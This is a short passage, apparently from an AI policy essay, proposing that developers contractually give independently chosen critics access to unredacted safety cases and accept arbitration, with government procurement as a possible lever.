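A developer could set up a smaller version by contract without waiting for Congress. It could agree to give the unredacted safety case to critics chosen by an independent body, and to accept an arbitrator's rulings on access and redactions. It could also promise to publish a reply to each serious objection before releasing the model. The agreements with METR and other assessors already contain some of these terms, but none is known to let a third party choose the reviewers or overrule the developer's refusal of access.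 A government department that bought AI models could make both of these powers a condition of purchase, but only developers that wanted its business would have to accept them.
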